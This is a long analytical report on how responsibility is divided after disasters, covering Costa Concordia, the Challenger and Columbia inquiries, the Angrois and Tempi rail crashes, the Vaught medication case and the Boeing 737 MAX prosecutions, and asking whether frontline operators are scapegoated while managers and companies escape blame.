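On the evening of 13 January 2012, the cruise ship Costa Concordia left Civitavecchia, near Rome, for Savona with 4,229 people on board. Ships normally passed the island of Giglio more than four nautical miles out. The captain, Francesco Schettino, went much closer to perform a "salute", an old custom of sailing near the shore to greet people on land. He had invited the head waiter, who came from Giglio, to watch from the bridge.

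The ship had made a similar pass in August 2011 with the approval of the company, Costa Cruises, but in daylight, during an island festival, and farther from the rocks. Schettino claimed that managers had told him to perform the January salute as well. Costa replied only that the ship's course was not a defined route for passing Giglio, which did not settle whether anyone ashore had encouraged him.

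The Marine Casualties Investigative Body's *Cruise Ship Costa Concordia*, the official Italian safety report, strongly criticizes Schettino's navigation. He had planned to pass unsafely close to a poorly lit shore at night, at about 16 knots. Schettino said he had switched off an alarm on the navigation system and steered by sight. He noticed the danger too late, and at 21:45 the rocks tore a 53-metre gash in the hull. Water flooded five adjoining watertight compartments that held most of the vital machinery, far more damage than the rules required the ship to survive.

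Schettino's handling of the emergency, in which 32 people died, was worse. He did not alert the rescue authorities, who learned of the trouble from someone ashore. When they contacted the ship, an officer told them it had only had a power failure. Schettino reported the breach at 22:26 and sent a distress call at 22:38, after the authorities had insisted. He ordered everyone to abandon ship at 22:54, 69 minutes after the impact. At 00:34 he told the authorities that he was in a lifeboat, which he later said he had slipped and fallen into. He had left about 300 people on board and never went back, although a coastguard captain repeatedly ordered him to.

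Other people and the ship's equipment made matters worse. According to Professional Mariner, the investigators called the bridge team's failure to warn the captain "reprehensible", and company officials were also slow to act after the impact. Seatrade Cruise News' *Costa Concordia casualty probe pinpoints series of human failures* mentions the captain's distraction and the officers' failure to question his orders. The emergency generator worked only intermittently, and about 600 passengers who had just boarded had not yet had an evacuation drill. Seafarers' Rights International's *IMO to meet this month to consider recommendations from inquiry* reports that the investigators named the human element as the root cause but also listed technical and design shortcomings.

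The penalties were very unequal:

| Defendant | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Francesco Schettino | Captain | 16 years in prison |
| Roberto Ferrarini | Costa's crisis director, ashore | 2 years and 10 months |
| Manrico Giampedroni | Cabin service director | 2 years and 6 months |
| Ciro Ambrosio, Silvia Coronica and Jacob Rusli Bin | First officer, third officer and helmsman | Between one and two years each |
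| Costa Cruises | Company | A €1 million settlement in place of a trial |

Costa settled in April 2013. The five other defendants made plea bargains that July, and judicial sources told reporters that none of them was likely to go to jail. Schettino also asked for one, without success. A court convicted him in 2015 of manslaughter, causing the shipwreck and abandoning the ship, and he began his sentence in May 2017 after losing his appeals.

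### How much blame the captain deserved

Catino argues that the usual account of the wreck starts too late. The investigations traced events from the ship's last departure, a few hours before the impact, while Catino starts with the earlier salutes, in which a ship almost 300 metres long had passed within a few dozen metres of land. He considers these near misses, but people around the company celebrated them. On the day of the wreck, a post on Costa's website praised Schettino.

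He also blames the company for how it selected and trained its officers and for the technology it gave them, and he points to mistakes by everyone on the bridge. He thinks contempt for the captain's character helped hide these failings. Once people saw Schettino as a coward, they were ready to believe that he alone had caused the disaster.

The case against Schettino, however, rests on his actions and knowledge rather than his character. Approval for a pass in daylight did not entitle him to go closer at night. He controlled the distance and speed, knew he was steering by sight, and had the authority as captain to refuse a salute even if managers had asked for one. The company's enthusiasm for salutes may explain why he sailed close to Giglio, but it explains neither the 69 minutes before the order to abandon ship nor his departure while passengers were still on board. Any captain would know,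 without special training, to order an evacuation promptly and stay until the passengers were off.

Schettino therefore deserved severe blame, and his 16-year sentence is not in itself evidence that he was a scapegoat. Catino's argument is much stronger as a complaint about how lightly the company was punished. Ferrarini was the only convicted defendant who worked ashore, and his offence was understating the disaster and delaying the response to it. Nobody went to prison for letting salutes become routine. The company's €1 million settlement was also tiny for the owner of a $612 million ship.

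The helmsman, Rusli Bin, has a stronger case than his captain that he took too much of the blame. His offence was steering the wrong way after Schettino ordered a last-minute correction. He had no say over the route or speed, and he was carrying out the order in an emergency someone else had created. His sentence was light, but he still received a criminal conviction, while Costa's senior executives did not.

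The company's gains were also limited. It avoided a trial, but nobody can show that it would have faced one if it had defended its captain. It still had to compensate passengers and remove the wreck, and the disaster's total cost was about $2 billion. Shares in its parent company, Carnival, at first fell by 18 per cent. Blaming the captain did not convince everyone that cruises were safe, and bookings for Carnival's other cruise lines fell by around 15 per cent over the next twelve days.

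### Whether audiences accept the blame

Experiments suggest that accusing an employee can help a company. The Public Affairs Council, an American association, describes one in which people judged fictional cases of misconduct, such as tax evasion or water pollution. They were less eager to punish a company that blamed individuals within it.

Antonetti and Baghi (2019), in *When Blame-Giving Crisis Communications are Persuasive*, studied when a company benefits from blaming someone else. Earlier research had found that people often resent such messages as unfair excuses. In four experiments, a company blamed either an employee or a supplier. Blaming someone could make the company seem more ethical than apologizing or staying silent did, and people were then less inclined to criticize the company to others.

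The effect depended on a credible third party identifying who was responsible and on the company describing the culprit vividly and in detail. When people doubted the company's honesty, they saw the accusation as manipulative and it backfired. To create that doubt, the researchers had some participants read a news story about a firm that had invented its profits, while others read about a new Volkswagen model.

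These results complicate Roulet and Pichler's theory. Doubt about who was responsible lets a company accuse an employee, but people believe the accusation only when a source they trust has removed some of that doubt. After an accident, that source is often the safety agency. An airline that blames its pilots without outside support may look evasive, but it becomes more believable if a preliminary report contains one damaging fact about the crew. Investigators can therefore help an employer shift blame even when their report is fair.

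The experiments measured attitudes and intentions, not ticket sales or verdicts. Participants also judged an invented company, with nobody to present the employee's side. In a real case, a union or a bereaved family may present it, as the pilots' federation and the captain's father have since the Air India crash.

### Workers who resisted

The person blamed can sometimes affect the outcome. Djabi and Sitte de Longueval studied seven cases at a French state-owned rail freight company during a difficult reorganization. Work groups had turned on colleagues who seemed to represent the changes they disliked. Some targets were managers from business schools, and one was a woman driver in a team of men who resented women entering the job. Their colleagues insulted, ignored or obstructed them.

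In four cases the target avoided the group or left it, and management backed the persecutors or did nothing to help. Two of these targets ended up isolated and two left. In the other three cases, the target resisted by seeking management's help or by adapting to the group's informal rules, and managers gave at least partial support. Most colleagues accepted two of these targets again. In the third case the group split into two camps, with the target in one of them.

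Earlier writers described the scapegoat's exclusion as almost inevitable, but these cases show that it is not. They do not show that resistance was the reason, because everyone who resisted also had some support from management and nobody who fled did. Support alone may have made the difference, and it may also have given people the courage to resist. The cases involved bullying rather than accidents, and an operator suspended after a fatal crash has far less chance to win over colleagues. But a manager's decision to support or abandon an operator may well matter after an accident too.

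### When leaders take the blame

Organizations scapegoat leaders too. In *Power and Managerial Dismissal* (1992), Warren Boeker studied semiconductor companies and found that after poor results, powerful chief executives tended to keep their jobs while their subordinates, who were senior managers rather than frontline workers, lost theirs. Less powerful chief executives were more likely to be dismissed themselves. *Of Scapegoats and Signals* (Gangloff, Connelly and Shook, 2016) examines how investors react when a company replaces its chief executive after wrongdoing. As the title suggests, a board can use the change to signal to investors that it has dealt with the problem.

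These two studies concern business failure and misconduct, but leaders also lose their jobs after accidents. When a Japan Air Lines jet crashed in 1985 and killed more than 500 people, a major newspaper immediately called the chief executive's resignation unavoidable. He apologized and resigned before anyone had identified the cause. *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents* (Zemba, Young and Morris, 2006) uses his case to introduce a theory of why people blame leaders who did nothing to cause an accident. According to the theory, people first hold the organization responsible and then extend the blame to whoever represents it, because an organization cannot feel shame or go to prison.

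The researchers tested this on accidents that the leader could not have caused. In one study, 325 residents of Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo, read about a shipping company driver who injured someone while speeding. In one version, the head of the company had taken office too recently to have caused the accident. Other studies compared Japanese and American students. Across the research, Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to blame the leader as the organization's representative, and Asian Americans were more likely than European Americans to do so.

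Zemba and colleagues also mention the director of a Tokyo hospital who resigned in 2002 over a medical accident and its cover-up, although he had started the job after the cover-up. He was a scapegoat too, because he had authority over the hospital when the scandal broke but no control over the events that caused it.

Blame is more likely to reach a leader when someone above them, such as a board, an owner or a minister, has both the power and a reason to remove them. Political opponents add pressure when the leader is a minister or a minister's appointee. The evidence also affects who gets blamed. A captain is a believable culprit for a single reckless pass, but it is much harder to blame one crew for a repeated failure, such as the open doors on the Herald and its sister ships, or to protect managers who received a written warning.

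A union or a determined family can shift blame up the hierarchy by finding and publishing such evidence. Managers can more easily keep the blame on the operator when the operator has no such ally and the relevant documents stay inside the company.

Leaders often face a different kind of penalty from operators. Schettino was imprisoned, for example, while the head of Japan Air Lines lost his post. A leader's resignation, like a pilot's dismissal, can also reassure the public even if the equipment, budget and timetable stay the same.

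## How the Challenger and Columbia inquiries divided blame

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The inquiries into these losses are probably the best-known cases in which official investigators blamed people and institutions well above the operators. The Challenger inquiry concentrated on managers, while the Columbia inquiry also held Congress and the White House responsible.

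### Challenger's joint and the decision to launch

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Each of its two booster rockets consisted of stacked segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the seals in one joint of the right booster failed and let hot gas escape. The gas caused the external fuel tank to rupture.

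Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Some engineers had distrusted the joint for years. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a NASA history of Marshall, describes a 1977 pressure test in which the joint opened wider than expected and both of its O-rings leaked. Two Marshall engineers, John Miller and Leon Ray, later called the design "completely unacceptable". Thiokol and Marshall's managers kept it, mainly because the joints had not leaked in test firings of whole motors.

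Hot gas then damaged O-rings on several shuttle flights. In December 1982 NASA classed the joint as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After more serious damage in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had passed the first ring on that flight than on any other. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, feared that cold, stiff rubber would take too long to close the joint. That evening Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F.

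George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch until they realized nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund, Mason and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch.

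Lund later told the commission that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove it would fail, and he could not.

The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the argument. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, shortly before midnight. They discussed the bad weather facing the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings.

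### Whom the Rogers Commission held responsible

President Reagan appointed the commission, led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. It called the decision to launch "flawed" and mainly criticized managers at Marshall and Thiokol. The Marshall managers had tended to deal with serious problems among themselves instead of reporting them to their superiors. The Thiokol managers had reversed their advice, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Managers Broke Oldest Rule in the Book* noted that Mulloy received especially harsh criticism.

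Mulloy deserved much of the blame under the test of control, knowledge and authority. He knew about the earlier damage, heard the engineers' warning and could have passed it on to Aldrich. He said in his defence that he had reported the O-ring problem in earlier flight reviews and that the dispute that night was a matter for his level of management. The commission replied that his reports had not conveyed how serious the problem was. Reinartz shared the responsibility because, by his own testimony, he decided not to tell Aldrich even though his deputy had advised him to.

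The Rogers Commission looked beyond these decisions in two chapters of its report. One, "The Silent Safety Program", described how small a part NASA's safety staff had played. Commission members heard many hours of testimony before they realized that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety specialist to the telephone conference, and the quality staff at Marshall reported to the official who developed the hardware they checked.

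The other chapter concerned the launch schedule. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and hoped to reach 24 a year by 1990. It lacked the spare parts, training facilities and staff to fly that often. The Rogers Commission quoted a policy Reagan had announced in 1982, which made a "fully operational and cost-effective" shuttle the programme's first priority. But the commission blamed NASA for setting a schedule without providing enough resources to meet it.

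NASA did not control its own budget, however. The sociologist Diane Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that the commission held the agency responsible for cuts in safety staff without mentioning the outside budget decisions that had forced NASA's leaders to economize. A presidential commission had an obvious reason to spare the president, but its members may also have followed the usual practice, since accident investigators at the time rarely examined national budgets.

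Congress was more candid about its own part. The House Committee on Science and Technology admitted in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) that it, the rest of Congress and the administration had all contributed to the pressure to fly. Theories of blame avoidance would not predict this admission, although it threatened nobody's job because so many politicians shared the blame.

The committee also disagreed with the commission that poor communication was the underlying problem. It blamed the accident on years of poor technical decisions by top people at NASA and its contractor. It agreed that Marshall should have reported the engineers' warning, but NASA had presented information about the joint to managers at every level, including in at least one detailed briefing at headquarters. If the committee was right, the commission was too lenient with senior officials. They did not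 know about the argument the night before the launch, but they had already had the chance to ground the shuttle until engineers fixed the joint.

### What happened to the managers and engineers

The managers the commission criticized lost their positions, but nobody faced criminal charges. Mulloy and Marshall's director, William Lucas, retired from NASA in 1986, and Reinartz gave up his post. At Thiokol, Mason took early retirement and Lund moved to another job.

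Two of the engineers who had opposed the launch also suffered for telling the commission about their objections. Thiokol's managers kept Boisjoly away from NASA, and many of his colleagues shunned him. He went on sick leave within months and never returned to the company. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for trying to prevent the launch.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had argued with Mulloy and Reinartz during the break. He told them that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. After he testified, Thiokol demoted him. The company reinstated him when members of Congress threatened its contracts with NASA, and he went on to lead the redesign of the joint.

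The company retaliated against both engineers for contradicting it, but they were not scapegoats for the accident, because it did not accuse them of causing it. An operator who explains after an accident what managers knew may run the same risk, usually without the chance to testify before a presidential commission.

### Columbia

Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had fallen off the external tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, hot gas entered the hole and destroyed the wing from the inside.

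Foam had hit the shuttle on its first flight in 1981 and on many later ones. The designers had expected some damage to the heat-shield tiles and had budgeted for replacing them. NASA therefore came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers studying the strike wanted the military to photograph the wing. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, ended the effort after finding no formal requirement for the pictures. Mission control emailed the crew about the strike and assured them that it was no cause for concern.

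The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticizes the common practice of ending an investigation once investigators have found the broken part and the person most closely connected with it. The board gave the examples of an operator who pulled the wrong switches, an engineer who made a mistake in an analysis and a manager who made bad decisions. It warned that investigators who stop there will repair the part, replace or retrain the person and wrongly believe that they have solved the problem.

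The board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. The engineers studying the strike had little direct contact with Ham's team. Safety staff often accepted serious risks without proper analysis. The board had expected NASA's safety organization to be much stronger than the one the Rogers Commission described in 1986, but it found many of the same weaknesses. After Challenger, NASA had created a safety office at headquarters but had not given it the direct authority the commission recommended.

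The board also looked outside NASA for the causes of these weaknesses. Funding had risen after Challenger and then fallen, while the agency had to help build the International Space Station on a tight timetable. NASA responded by cutting safety staff and giving more of their work to contractors. Under a large contract that began in 1996, it gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. The board found that decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters had started the chain of events that led to the accident, and called on the White House and Congress to take responsibility for safety in future.

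The two inquiries differed mainly in how far they extended responsibility:

| | Rogers Commission | Columbia Accident Investigation Board |
|---|---|---|
| Physical cause | Failed seals in a booster joint | Foam that broke the front edge of a wing |
| Main explanation of the decisions | Poor judgement and communication by managers | NASA's history, culture and structure |
| Whom it held responsible | Managers at Marshall and Thiokol, and NASA's leaders for the schedule | NASA as a whole, the White House and Congress |
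| Main organizational remedies | New reporting rules, an independent safety office and a realistic flight rate | An independent technical authority, separate funding for safety and better training for mission managers |
| What it left out | The people who set NASA's budget | Clear guidance on how to change the culture |

The Columbia board said that people must always take responsibility for their actions, but that retirements, resignations and transfers alone could not solve NASA's problems.

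The programme manager, Ron Dittemore, announced his resignation in April 2003. In July, a month before the report came out, NASA reassigned Ham and two other shuttle managers, but one of the three, Ralph Roe, soon became head of a new NASA centre for engineering and safety. The head of NASA stayed until 2005, and nobody in Congress or the White House faced comparable consequences.

### Normalization of deviance and structural secrecy

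Vaughan published a study of Challenger in 1996, and her explanation applies to both accidents. She calls its first part the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from what they originally expected because nothing terrible follows. The shuttle's designers had not intended hot gas to reach the O-rings. When it did, engineers analysed the damage and judged it safe to fly again. The shuttle returned, so the next time they saw the same damage, it was within their experience.

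The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with O-ring damage might be followed by one without, which suggested that a repair had worked. Others were weak, because they arose in unusual conditions that engineers did not expect to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it seemed to show the machine was working as predicted.

Even Boisjoly had accepted some of this risk. The chart he showed NASA the night before the launch listed the dangers of a leak, but also the reasons to keep flying in normal conditions. He objected that the cold took this launch outside those conditions.

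The second part of the explanation is structural secrecy, in which the way an organization divides its work hides the seriousness of a problem from those who should intervene, even if nobody conceals anything. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, and managers at each level relied on analysis from below. Once the booster project had judged the damage acceptable, it reported that judgement up the hierarchy as settled. Aldrich testified that the project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the system for tracking anomalies never brought it to his attention.

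Vaughan argues that replacing managers after Challenger left the main causes in place. Their successors faced the same pressure to launch, and safety offices still depended on others for money. By the time of the Columbia accident seventeen years later, different people had made a very similar series of decisions about foam.

This fits the history well, but two accidents are not much evidence, and 87 shuttle flights returned safely between them. NASA also never fully carried out the commission's advice on safety, so the Columbia accident cannot show whether the commission misunderstood the problem or NASA did too little of what it advised. As Vaughan acknowledges, hindsight also makes it easy to overlook any accidents that the changes after Challenger prevented.

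The board's report also does not independently support Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff as a researcher and writer. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. Some of the evidence, however, does not depend on her and predates the loss of Columbia. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits US government spending, warned that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. In 1999 a review team told NASA that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk.

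### Whether the explanation excuses the managers

Critics, including the philosopher Robert Allinson, object that this account excuses managers who overrode their engineers. If culture and structure produced the launch, it can seem that no particular person decided on it. Boisjoly and two co-authors had defended the importance of individual responsibility in a 1989 article, several years before Vaughan's book.

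This objection is strongest when applied to the night before the launch. Normalization explains why managers had grown used to damaged O-rings, but Thiokol broke with the routine when it first recommended waiting. Lund recognized afterwards that Thiokol and Marshall had reversed their usual roles. Structural secrecy also explains little about that night, because Reinartz and Mulloy knew of the dispute and spoke to Aldrich by telephone.

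The reply is that explaining a decision does not excuse it, and that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe. Hardy testified that the discussion was much like those before earlier flights. Thiokol's evidence was also ambiguous, since soot had passed an O-ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C), and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. Nobody spoke when Reinartz asked at the end of the call whether anyone disagreed.

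*The Challenger Accident* defends Marshall more strongly. It argues that the commission dismissed the testimony of the centre's engineers and managers, who had studied the joint and concluded that it was not hazardous, and so could not have prevented the accident. That argument is hard to accept because the same chapter describes how Miller and Ray warned of "catastrophic failure" in 1978 and asked for a redesign.

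The managers are easier to defend for the earlier flights than for the last one. For years, many engineers and managers believed the damage was tolerable, so it is unfair to single out a few of them. But on the night before the last launch, even a manager who honestly thought the engineers' evidence was weak could have told Aldrich that they disagreed. Mulloy and Reinartz deserve blame for not telling him, whatever share belongs to the people who set the schedule and the budget.

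### Why neither inquiry blamed the operators

Neither inquiry blamed the astronauts or the flight controllers. Challenger's crew knew nothing about the dispute over the O-rings and could not have stopped the leak. Columbia's crew had no reason to think the wing had a hole in it. Investigators therefore had no operator error to settle on as the cause. The two cases show that official blame can fall on managers, but not that the same investigators would have examined management as closely if a pilot had also made a mistake.

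After Challenger, most of the individual blame went no higher than the managers at Marshall and Thiokol. These middle managers were blamed as operators often are in other accidents, probably because their decisions were the closest to the disaster. After Columbia, the official explanation traced the causes as far as Congress and the White House, but the people reassigned were again mainly managers in the shuttle programme.

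NASA also responded to some of the board's findings about the organization with advice for individuals. In December 2003 it invited bids to change its culture within three years, and at first gave bidders only three weeks to apply. The firm it hired concentrated on training managers to listen and encouraging engineers to speak up. After Vaughan explained the board's findings at NASA headquarters, two administrators asked her about two engineers, one from each accident, who had raised the alarm but backed down when managers opposed them. They asked why NASA could not solve the problem by replacing the engineers.

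## How criminal law selects the operator

Unlike the inquiries into the shuttle accidents, a criminal court can send someone to prison. To convict a person over a fatal accident, prosecutors usually have to prove that the defendant caused the death, either by doing something or by failing to do something they had a legal duty to do, and that the defendant was seriously at fault. The court decides only whether there is enough evidence against the people charged, and does not rank everyone who contributed to the accident. The evidence is usually strongest against the operator.

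### Why an operator is easier to convict

The operator's part in an accident is usually a single act at a known time, such as a missed signal or an injection, and a recorder or witness can often confirm it. A manager's part may be spread over years of budgets and meetings. It is often an omission, which a court can punish only if the manager had a duty to act.

The operator also acted last. If a train driver had braked, for example, the train would have stayed on the track. A manager's decision did harm only through what other people did later, so the manager's lawyers can argue that the accident would have happened anyway or that the operator's mistake was the real cause.

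To prove fault, prosecutors can compare the operator's conduct with a written rule. Managers can reply that they met the industry's standards, relied on specialists and never received a warning. The structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA can protect managers in court, because it is hard to convict someone of ignoring a danger they never heard of.

Companies are harder still to convict of offences that require a state of mind, because a company has no mind. Under the "directing mind" rule that helped the owner of the Herald of Free Enterprise, English prosecutors had to find one guilty person at the top of a company before they could convict it. US federal courts are less strict and can convict a company of a crime that an employee committed at work and at least partly for the company's benefit, but prosecutors generally still have to show that some employee committed the crime.

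### A driver and a manager before the same court

On 24 July 2013 a Spanish express train approached a curve at Angrois, outside Santiago de Compostela, at about 200 km/h, where the limit was 80 km/h. The train derailed and killed 80 people, although the courts counted 79 homicides. The driver, Francisco José Garzón, had been on the phone with the train's conductor. ERTMS, a European control system that can brake a speeding train, did not cover the curve.

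Investigating judges treated dozens of officials and technicians at Adif, the state company that runs the track, as suspects. According to Praza Pública's *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026), several judges complained that Adif's complicated structure and fragmented railway rules made it hard to establish who was responsible. Only Garzón and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's former head of traffic safety, went to trial. In July 2024 a judge convicted both and sentenced each to two and a half years.

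On 23 January 2026 an appeal court upheld Garzón's conviction and acquitted Cortabitarte, as the public prosecutor and Adif had requested. According to El País' *La Audiencia de A Coruña exculpa al cargo de Adif* (2026), the judges found no specific action that Cortabitarte had been obliged to take but hadn't, and no driver's warning about the curve that had reached him. The trial judge had faulted him for omitting a full risk assessment, but the appeal judges were not convinced that one would have prevented the derailment. *Absuelven al exdirector de Seguridad de ADIF por el accidente de Angrois* (López Carbia, 2026) reports that the prosecution had to prove that link with a probability close to certainty, and that Cortabitarte had no power to decide whether the line got ERTMS.

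One of the three judges, Marta Canales Gantes, dissented. She thought that the rules did require a full assessment before the line opened and that Adif had knowingly transferred the whole risk of the curve to the driver.

Garzón's fault was serious, because he missed repeated signals and knew that nothing would brake the train automatically. Cortabitarte's acquittal may be correct, since he lacked authority over the missing system. But if Cortabitarte could not decide on ERTMS, someone else did, and that person was not tried. The court judged only the two defendants, so the driver was the only person convicted, although the line's designers had relied on him never to lose concentration there.

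### RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old recovering from a brain bleed, was due to have a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. She was anxious about the machine, so a doctor prescribed the sedative Versed. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse helping out across the unit, went to fetch it while talking to a trainee.

The hospital kept such drugs in a computerized cabinet that normally released only what a patient had been prescribed. Vaught typed "VE" and found no Versed, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override function, which opened a wider list of drugs, and typed "VE" again. She took the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

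She then missed several more signs. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that she had to mix with fluid before injecting it. The vial's cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. She injected the drug and left Murphey without monitoring her breathing. Staff found Murphey unresponsive about half an hour later, and she died the next day.

Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as she learned of it. The hospital dismissed her in January 2018 and also reached a confidential settlement with the family. It did not report the error to state or federal regulators, as it should have. Its doctors reported the death to the medical examiner without mentioning vecuronium, so the examiner attributed it to natural causes. The federal agency that runs Medicare learned of the error from an anonymous tip in October 2018. It threatened to stop Medicare payments to the hospital until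 the hospital produced a plan to correct its failings.

Prosecutors charged Vaught in February 2019 with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. They argued that she had ignored a series of warnings. Her defence was that overrides were routine at Vanderbilt, where a recent change to the computer system had caused delays at the cabinets, and that nurses could hardly get a bag of fluid without one. The imaging area also had no barcode reader that could have caught the wrong drug. A state investigator testified that the hospital bore a heavy burden of responsibility for the death, but nobody charged the hospital or its managers.

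On 25 March 2022 the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. In Tennessee, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and disregards it, while a criminally negligent person fails to notice a risk that any careful person would have noticed. That May the judge sentenced her to three years of probation and allowed her to have the conviction erased if she completed probation. The state nursing board had already revoked her licence.

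The homicide verdict is defensible on the evidence about Vaught alone. Using an override was normal on that ward, but she neither read the label nor watched the patient, which was a grave failure. She had nearly full control at that moment but no authority over the cabinet or the missing barcode reader. The hospital had that authority, and its failure to report the death properly was not a hurried slip. Vaught was a scapegoat in the limited sense that she alone was criminally punished for faults that were partly the hospital's.

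### Cases with other results

Prosecutors do not always convict the operator, and they sometimes charge people much further up.

| Accident | Individuals | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Lac-Mégantic oil train, Canada, 2013 (47 dead) | Jury acquitted the driver, a traffic controller and a manager of criminal negligence | Prosecutors dropped the criminal negligence charges |
| Deepwater Horizon oil rig, Gulf of Mexico, 2010 (11 dead) | One rig supervisor acquitted, the other given ten months' probation for pollution | BP pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4 billion |
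| Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 (346 dead) | Jury acquitted Boeing's chief technical pilot | Settlements, but no conviction |
| Tempi rail collision, Greece, 2023 (57 dead) | 36 people on trial | None on trial |

At Lac-Mégantic, Tom Harding parked a train of crude oil on a slope for the night. He was working alone, as his railway permitted. He set seven hand brakes and relied on the locomotive's air brakes for the rest of the holding force. Safety investigators later estimated that at least 17 hand brakes were necessary. After a fire, firefighters shut the engine down. The air brakes then lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town.

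The jury acquitted all three men in January 2018 after nine days of deliberation. Jurors did not give reasons, but criminal negligence requires a marked and substantial departure from what a reasonable person would have done, and the defence had presented Harding's choices as ordinary practice at a badly run railway. Harding later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence over the brakes and served six months in the community. Several managers were fined, and the railway, by then bankrupt, was fined for polluting the water.

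In the Deepwater Horizon case, prosecutors accused BP's two supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, of accepting an abnormal pressure reading as safe before the well blew out. BP had already pleaded guilty to eleven counts under an old law on deaths aboard ships, and admitted in its plea that the two supervisors' negligence had caused the deaths. The courts then ruled that this law did not cover the supervisors' jobs, and prosecutors dropped the remaining manslaughter charges in 2015 for lack of proof. BP's conviction is a rare success against a very large company, but it rested on BP blaming two employees whom no court ever convicted of the deaths.

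Prosecutors in the Boeing case avoided the question of who had caused the deaths. They charged the company with conspiring to deceive the FAA about MCAS, software that had repeatedly pushed the noses of both aircraft down because of a faulty sensor. In January 2021 they agreed to defer the case if Boeing paid $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, according to American Machinist's *737 MAX Fraud Charge Settled*, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. According to PubKGroup's summary of the agreement, the Justice Department did not require an independent monitor because it attributed the deception to specific individuals.

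The only individual the US Department of Justice charged was Mark Forkner, who had advised the FAA on what pilots needed to know about the MAX. The department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* alleges that he learned of an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and hid it. According to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a senior engineer testified that he had told Forkner of the change by telephone, but the defence pointed out that no record of the call existed and that Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group an outdated document. The jury acquitted Forkner in under two hours in March 2022, two days before the verdict on Vaught.

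Forkner had no part in designing MCAS, and the trial did not examine why its flaws had gone uncorrected. He was not a frontline operator, but prosecutors seem to have chosen him for a similar reason, which is that he had left a record of particular statements. In one message he wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". When dozens of engineers and executives make a decision together, they leave fewer statements of that kind.

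In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. A new agreement in May 2025 replaced the prosecution with a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge dismissed the charge that November. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to revive the charge in March 2026. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court declined to rehear the case that May.

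The Tempi case is the strongest evidence here that prosecutors can charge people other than the operator. On 28 February 2023 a passenger train travelling on the wrong track collided with a freight train. WTOP News' *After years of grief, trial opens over Greek rail disaster* (2026) lists station masters, their supervisor, senior ministry staff and former executives of the train company among the defendants. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the prosecution alleges that the defendants knew the signalling, remote control and automatic protection had not worked since 2019. Thirty-three of them face charges that can carry a life sentence.

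None of the 36 defendants is a politician, as Mediafax's *Grecia* notes, although a safety upgrade begun in 2014 was still unfinished at the time of the collision. The Greek constitution allows only parliament to start a prosecution of ministers over their official acts, and parliament has opened a separate inquiry. The trial began in March 2026 and may last two years. Witnesses were still giving evidence on 14 September, according to the Greek news site Iefimerida, so nobody yet knows whether the charges against the senior defendants will hold up better than those against Cortabitarte.

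### Corporate manslaughter laws

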